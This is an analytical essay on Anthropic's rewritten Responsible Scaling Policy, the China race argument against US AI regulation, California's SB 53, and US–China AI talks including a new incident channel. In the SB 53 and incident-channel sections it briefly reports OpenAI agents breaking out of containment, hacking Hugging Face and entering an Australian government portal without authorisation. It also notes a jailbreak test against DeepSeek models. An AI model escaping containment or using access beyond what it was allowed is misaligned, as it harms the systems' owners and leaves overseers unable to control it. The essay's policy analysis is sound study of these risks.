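This makes Anthropic more open. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources, which a company would not publish as advertising. The added openness does little for accountability, since Anthropic still sets the goals, grades itself and decides what happens if it falls short.

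Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. By July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then at version 3.4, included a non-binding statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had also begun putting competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. Finally, the strictest safeguards were too hard for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was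 "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic put more weight on what other developers would do. It said that if one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive made the same point to TIME, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) repeated the remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

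Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic might then have to pause for several years to build the required security. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold would have badly damaged the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. But a rule that gives the tester such a strong reason to miss the danger is a bad rule, and this seems to me a better argument for the rewrite than the one about rivals.

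 The two are connected, though, because a pause would have cost Anthropic far less if its rivals had stopped too.

Neither the new policy nor the announcement names China or any other country as a competitor. They mention foreign states as possible thieves of model weights, and governments in general as regulators. Karnofsky says some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. The 2023 policy gave a rogue state as its example of a reckless developer, but in the later clauses Anthropic wrote only of actors, developers and competitors.

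### The critics

Many of the complaints are about trust. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Another said the change broke "a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment, but says the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if others did not follow. His account is fair for the policy from October 2024 onward, when the clause about rivals appeared. The 2023 version had only the emergency exception, and people who relied on it have good reason to feel misled.

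Other critics doubt that the policy ever restrained the company much, or that it does now. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that the new version contains no hard commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without also adopting the new reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* (2026) describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which then encourages further loosening.

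In November 2026 the same centre organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web covered it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the withdrawn promise to pause. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings but disagree about what it should do instead.

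Two resignations that autumn added testimony from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called that company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Coxon's account is more relevant to racing, and it covers both domestic and foreign rivals. But it is one researcher's judgement of two companies' priorities, and it doesn't link any particular decision to either kind of rival.

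### Does a careful developer have to stay in front?

Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one. This justifies carrying on only if a less careful rival is close behind and Anthropic uses its lead for safety.

Whether a rival is close enough depends on the length of the pause. With the best Chinese models about three months behind, a pause of a few weeks would probably not have let a Chinese developer take the lead. A pause of several years, which Karnofsky feared, almost certainly would have. OpenAI and Google could overtake Anthropic sooner. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, a pause by all the leading American companies would slow them too. A pause by Anthropic alone would slow them little, because they could distil its American rivals' models instead.

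The evidence that rivals are less careful is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Its reviewers concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". But they ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so Anthropic's lead would not necessarily pass to a careless company. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls, and DeepSeek could make the same objection.

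Anthropic has promised to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes its lead is significant. It has also promised to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. It has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the dangerous case in the race models.

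The promise is also hard to trigger. "Highly capable" originally meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not qualify if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, however much they contributed. The company could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research, and be well ahead of everyone else, without the promise requiring it to delay.

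### Rival companies or a rival state

Most of Anthropic's case for dropping the promise would apply even without Chinese competition, because an American competitor such as OpenAI, Google or xAI could have carried on while it paused. One LessWrong commenter also noted that Anthropic's leaders stand to become very rich when the company goes public, which gives them a reason to carry on that is unrelated to China.

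State rivalry probably made the promise harder to keep. Karnofsky thought the old policy's demand for security against state-backed hackers was one of the main things that would force a long pause, and China is an obvious source of such hackers. Rivalry may also explain part of the political shift towards competitiveness that Anthropic complained about. If the US government had imposed the same safeguards on every American developer, Anthropic would have had less to lose by adopting them, although it would still have had to worry about Chinese companies.

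So far, Anthropic has changed its promises more than its conduct. It did not lower its existing safeguards, and in April 2026, two months after rewriting the policy, it warned the public about Claude Mythos Preview and kept the model unreleased. The change will matter if Anthropic builds a model that the old policy would have stopped. By its own reasoning, it would then pause only if its American and Chinese competitors did too. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore help only if each government imposed it on its own companies.

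## The China argument against American AI regulation

Anthropic would have less reason to fear pausing alone if the law made its American competitors pause too, but Congress has passed no such law. Opponents of such a law cite the cost of compliance and the danger of writing rules too early, among other reasons. Their most common national security argument is that American safety rules would let China win the AI race.

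### Hearings, submissions and the AI Action Plan

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, held a hearing on "Winning the AI Race". In announcing it, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects this and many similar statements. At the hearing Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said she also wanted to beat China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". All three accepted that there was a race, so they mostly disagreed about which rules would slow American developers.

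The companies had already made their case in March, in submissions to the government about its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It said state laws could damage competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also wrote of maintaining American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly.

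Later in May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

The White House published the AI Action Plan three weeks after that vote, under the title *Winning the Race*. President Trump had ordered it in January to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", after cancelling his predecessor's executive order on AI on the grounds that it threatened American leadership. Under the plan, federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money. The rivalry was a reason for more testing as well as fewer rules, and the plan gave CAISI, the government's testing centre, the job of checking frontier models for national-security risks.

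### The attempt to override state laws

After the Senate vote, Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight the states' AI rules in court. The order also cut off part of a federal broadband fund from any state whose AI rules counted as "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

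Colorado backed down before any court had ruled on that question. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the state's AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC says the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. However, the original act mostly concerned automated decisions about things like jobs and loans, so replacing it had little effect on how developers handle the dangers of frontier models.

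In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In July the two introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). This bill would require frontier developers to publish how they manage risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies. States could not add new duties for developers in those areas.

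Obernolte said the bill he proposed with Franklin would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A politician who wants America to stay ahead can therefore support binding safety rules, at least if they are national.

Neither proposal has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum, so that states could keep stricter laws. The fight over wording will probably matter more than the executive orders, because a statute can do what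 EPIC says an order can't.

### What became of California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is the state law that matters most to frontier developers. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis. Large developers must also regularly send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

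California's SB 53 is in force, and the state is still working out the details. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. California's first annual public summary of incidents is not due until 2027 and will not identify the companies, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

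California's AI safety law, SB 53, has already failed to cover one serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his stricter bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

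California's legislators opened their new session in December 2026 with more bills, including some on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that some could conflict with the three-year ban in the Great American AI Act, which nobody has yet formally introduced. So far, the China argument has helped keep Congress from regulating frontier AI, but it has not stopped three large states from doing so.

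### The premises

Those who say that safety rules would hand victory to China need four things to be true:

1. The two countries are in a race with a decisive prize.
2. Safety rules slow American developers enough to affect the result.
3. China does not put a similar burden on its own developers.
4. Losing would be worse than the extra risk of going without the rules.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, has written the fullest objection to this argument. He calls the policy of winning first and dealing with the risks afterwards the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that national security is the right goal but argues that removing safeguards doesn't achieve it, because each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other and both end up more exposed. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

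### A decisive prize

Abiri doubts that any lead will last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Methods spread through open-weight models, published research and researchers who change jobs, and efficiency improves so quickly that followers need much less money than leaders did. The cost of running a model fell 280-fold in about two years. A country that gives up safeguards for speed therefore gains a lead of months. The lag of about three months in December 2026 fits this account well.

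People who expect a decisive prize reply that the pattern will end once AI can do AI research by itself, because the leader's systems would then improve themselves faster than anyone could copy them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks a temporary lead could become a durable one.

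Abiri's figures cannot settle this, because they come from years when people did most of the research. They would also count against his side if a short lead could become permanent, because a three-month lead would then be a reason to worry about even small delays.

China doesn't act as though AI were a single race that it must win. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers pursue other kinds of progress because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. When President Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the official summary called for a strong focus on applications, although Xi also wanted China to master advanced chips. Chinese companies also compete hard on price, for example with Kimi K3 against Anthropic's model.

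If the contest is partly about who uses AI most widely and cheaply, rules for a handful of frontier developers have less effect on its outcome, and rules for the hospitals, banks and factories that use AI could have more. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to keep their rules for these users.

### How much rules slow a developer

Abiri argues that good regulation costs little and can even speed up innovation, but much of his evidence comes from other industries. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision got them authorised 40% faster than usual, and California's rules on electric cars helped to create Tesla. Some of the evidence he presents as specific to AI is weak. After IBM adopted standards for recording where data came from, it more than halved the time it took to clear outside data for use, but that is a poor guide to the cost of testing whether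 a model can help build a weapon. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear rules as the main thing that would make the market grow, but the market in question was digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

His example of drug regulation may help his opponents. American regulators cut the median review time for a new drug from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months. If American developers had to wait that long to release each frontier model, and Chinese developers did not, the delay would be about three times the current American lead. The American developers could keep training better models during the wait, but they would lose customers and revenue to rivals.

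Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

SB 53 is far lighter than any of this. Developers need no permission to release a model, and a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company that spends billions on data centres. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, supports this approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Singer and colleagues report striking advances in AI during the year after the law passed, though nobody knows how fast progress would have been without it.

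An American developer could reasonably object that months of compulsory review would help China. That objection is hard to make against publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents, which is what SB 53 requires. But SB 53 is a light burden partly because it requires so little, as the Hugging Face case showed. A law that caught such incidents and forced developers to fix the causes would be a heavier burden, and nobody has good evidence of how much heavier.

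### The burden on Chinese developers

When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that Biden's executive order had held back American companies. He said Biden had not asked whether China would do the same, which it "obviously" would not.

China had binding rules for generative AI by August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public must register its algorithm, pass a security assessment and keep the output consistent with "core socialist values". Baidu held back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators completed the assessment. The process later sped up, and most leading models cleared it within weeks. Regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. The United States has no comparable rule requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a chatbot.

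China has also relaxed its rules to help its companies. The draft of the 2023 measures would have required a licence for every service, but regulators dropped this requirement from the final version. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri presents China both as a strict regulator and as a country that loosens rules in order to race. Both can be right, because Beijing has kept its controls on content while removing procedures that slowed companies down.

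The 2023 rules also apply only to services for the public, so a Chinese developer can use a powerful model internally without triggering them, whereas SB 53 covers internal use. China does burden its developers, in some ways more heavily than the United States does. But much of that burden serves political control and does less to make developers look for abilities in their models such as hacking or designing biological weapons.

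Some Chinese developers look for risks in their models. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

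Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of restraint than a promise. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up some ability while it was still behind its American competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies will use any advantage they can get. However, the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%. Because Moonshot published the weights, other people can also try to train the missing skills back in.

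There is also evidence of weaker safety practice in China. In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in the result, and the models are now old, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The best American developers are probably more careful than most Chinese ones, but the Future of Life Institute gave xAI the same failing grade as DeepSeek.

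### Is American leadership a safety measure?

The best reply to Abiri is that the United States can use a lead in AI to make the world safer later. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States first get so far ahead that China knows it cannot win. America would then offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not to interfere with China's government, if China accepted safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. Amodei similarly hopes that democracies can turn an AI lead into a lasting advantage. On this view, a safety rule that makes America lose its lead makes the world less safe, because America also loses the chance to set rules for everyone.

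Chatham House, a London research institute, finds that opponents of a slowdown often argue that the winner of the AI race might gain an advantage no rival could match, so losing would threaten a country's existence. It also describes a deadlock that makes the eventual bargain doubtful. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, says that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into risk rules that America had defined alone (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026). Aschenbrenner answers that a beaten China would have no choice, but he also recognises that China might try to sabotage the leader before then.

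The plan also requires the winner to control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the main assumption that separates the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligence will escape human control. If nobody can control the system, an American victory is no safer than a Chinese one. Abiri argues that, in the nearer term, racing without safeguards could spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that rivals would have the same abilities a few months later anyway. His case is strongest for biological weapons, because screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker whichever country's model they had used. It is weaker for foreign propaganda, because American rules cannot stop another government from using its own models.

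Whether losing to China is worse than the added risk of an AI catastrophe depends on the rule. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but raises the chance of a Chinese victory by two. It is worth having only if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the victory. If the rule instead delayed American developers by only a few days, it would barely raise China's chances, and even someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should want it. People who use the China argument rarely estimate how much a rule would change either probability.

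A national lead also does little for safety if American companies use it up by racing each other. A federal rule that slowed them all equally could turn some of the lead into time for testing. Someone who believes American leadership makes the world safer therefore has a good reason to want binding rules at home, as long as the delay they cause is shorter than the lead. Anthropic has supported both domestic rules and efforts to protect the lead, endorsing California's SB 53 in 2025 and asking for tighter export controls on chips.

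## Three Trump–Xi summits and the 2026 AI incident channel

American law can't bind Chinese developers, so anyone worried about a careless rival in China eventually needs some agreement with Beijing. The US and Chinese governments held one official dialogue on AI in 2024, and their presidents discussed the subject at three meetings in 2026. They agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about AI incidents and, according to the US Treasury secretary, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They kept competing as hard as before, and none of these promises requires developers to do anything.

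### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw AI as a topic that could help steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Both aims are good reasons to meet, but they suggest different plans for the next meeting.

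In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a preview of the 2026 talks, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

The Geneva channel ended with the change of president in Washington, as did the State Department post that had helped to lead it. Asia Society attributes the channel's end mainly to how it was staffed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue on the subject.

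### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Four days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The two leaders signed no document on AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would lead the talks for the United States, did not think they would be happening if China were ahead. He planned to put American practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators took the opposite view, saying Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If Bessent was right, the talks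 should have become harder as the gap closed, but they survived the release of Kimi K3 in July, when some Americans thought their country had lost its lead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks partly because he was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix the kind of security flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model could find. Another reason is probably convenience, since he also runs the trade talks with China. The arrangement puts AI on the agenda whenever the two sides meet, but a tariff dispute could delay the AI talks.

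### Washington, September 2026

The idea of an incident channel came from the Americans. On 20 September, before Xi's state visit, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Bessent wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

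By the end of the visit, China had accepted an AI incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and the Chinese government's text, which both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two texts are nearly identical, so officials probably negotiated a common text that each government then edited for its own audience.

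The American and Chinese accounts differ on the date of the next exchange and the name of the technology. The White House said the exchange would happen "by" November and the Chinese text said "in" November, which hardly matters. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says "AI" throughout. In July the consultant Paul Triolo had expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, but the only term announced was the new name for AI.

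A more serious gap is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Bessent's proposal in New York had covered threats to national security, but the published texts left out that condition. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way for either country to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). This comes closest to a definition, but it is the US side's description.

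The Americans also set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said it could not be allowed "to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi spoke of guarding together against the misuse of AI. Rivals can agree on that more easily than on slowing down, because the misuse is usually by third parties.

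### Shenzhen, November 2026

In the same speech, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the talks closest to developers' safety practice, but either government could share testing methods without requiring its own companies to test their models.

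The leaders met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

Bessent described a military understanding on CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

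The second version requires much less. A general who orders an attack has been involved in launching it, even if software then picks every target and nobody checks. It also wouldn't require that an operator be able to call off an autonomous weapon before it strikes, since a single strike is rarely a major operation. Probably no government would want to launch a major operation with no human involved, so this version may not require either country to change anything. It does extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war, in the same week as the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. On the American side, the understanding would apply to the Pentagon, which had punished Anthropic in a dispute partly about autonomous weapons.

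Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The main business left for that meeting is to finish the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to a tariff truce.

### Who has promised what

| Promise | Who is bound | To do what | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The two presidents | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Only by seeing inside each side's command systems |
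| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments | Hold a dialogue on AI | They announce a meeting |
| Washington, September 2026 | The two governments | Hold the next exchange in or by November | They announce it |
| Washington, September 2026 | The two governments | Set up a channel for AI incidents | They could announce that it is open, but outsiders would not know if one side withheld a warning |
| Washington, September 2026 | The two militaries | Conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" | They sign and publish it |
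| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The two presidents, according to Bessent | Involve a human in launching major military operations | Only by seeing inside each side's command systems |

Outsiders can check only the promises to meet or to sign something. The two promises about weapons matter more, but they depend entirely on trust, and the people who made them can leave office. The Lima statement was Biden's, and the earlier Geneva dialogue ended with his presidency.

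### How a warning would travel

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. If the portal had been Chinese, China's network defenders would have seen an intruder working from American servers and might well have suspected American spies. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that major powers could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation because they distrust each other. A quick message explaining that a company had lost control of its software might prevent a dangerous response.

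Before Washington could send that message, OpenAI would have to notice what its agent had done and tell the US government. Congress has passed no law that requires this, and reports under SB 53 go to California, usually with a 15-day deadline. The US government could therefore first learn of an incident from the newspapers and be unable to tell Beijing any sooner.

Somebody in Washington would then have to decide to pass the warning on. They might hesitate because an alert is embarrassing and may show a rival what an unreleased model can do. Ding's model of safety warnings suggests that the most advanced laboratories have the strongest reason to stay silent, and a government that wants to protect their lead might be reluctant to warn others too. An agreed list of incidents that each side must report would leave less room to hesitate.

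The warning must also reach someone who can use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent and He can call each other, but neither can tell a Chinese engineer which connections to block. For that, each country would need a 24-hour office with technical staff.

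Finally, the Chinese would have to believe the alert. A government that had ordered an attack could also claim that an AI had escaped. A useful alert would therefore include details that the other side could compare with its own records, such as when the intrusion began, which network addresses the agent used and whether the company has shut it down. These details would not reveal a model's weights, so the channel avoids the main problem with inspections, which is that they expose secrets.

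The channel is poorly suited to open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and uses it to attack an American bank, Moonshot and the Chinese government may both be unaware of the attack. Bessent's phrase about incidents involving a country's own models doesn't make clear whether China would have to warn the United States, or how it could. American companies run most of their best models on servers they control, so they are more likely to notice an incident. The United States might therefore send most of the alerts, which would be hard to defend in Congress.

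### Chips for safety

The United States could try to get more from China by offering something in return. Advanced chips are the obvious offer, because American export controls keep the best ones out of China. In a "chips for safety" bargain, Washington would relax some of the controls if Beijing accepted, for instance, outside testing of Chinese models or limits on publishing the weights of dangerous models.

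The Trump administration has kept the alert system separate from chip controls. The September talks on the system did not cover the controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, remained the best that China could buy with a licence.

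The best argument for refusing such a bargain is that China would keep the chips, which can train any model, but could quietly drop a safety promise that nobody can check. Some also worry about precedent. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, advised Trump before the September summit not to use Taiwan policy as leverage in any negotiation with Beijing. People who see chip controls as a security matter apply the same reasoning to chips, arguing that once a protection is negotiable, the other side will keep making offers for it.

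The race models partly support both sides. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest safety level a leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity between the racers. If a bargain reduces the lead from 0.2 to 0.15 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.3, that level rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so the bargain is worth making. If enmity fell only to 0.4, the level would drop to about 0.38. Selling chips makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead, and nobody knows how to predict whether it will.

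A bargain could also let China rent chips in an American-controlled data centre. Access could be switched off if China broke the agreement, which removes much of the objection about timing. The November restrictions moved in the opposite direction, since Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed". China may also not want the chips enough to bargain for them. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies build their own chips, though he thinks those companies are many years behind.

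So far the United States has got what it asked for without giving up any chips, but its requests were easy for China to grant. Trading chips for China's agreement would need serious consideration if the United States wanted a harder concession, such as inspectors in Chinese laboratories. Refusing to trade chips for a channel that mainly prevents misunderstandings was reasonable, because China needs the channel for the same reasons the United States does.

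### Arms control or theatre

Supporters of the channel point out that nuclear arms control also began modestly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could lead to war. The following year they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles. Xiao similarly argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Some Chinese scholars have suggested that joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety testing could come next.

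The 1971 agreement is a good model for the channel because it specified what each side had to report and how quickly. It is weaker evidence that small steps lead to large ones, because negotiations on missile limits had already begun in 1969 and both countries had their own reasons to want them. The Geneva dialogue of 2024 was a small step that led to one statement about nuclear weapons, followed by two years of silence. A line also helps only if someone answers it, and China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

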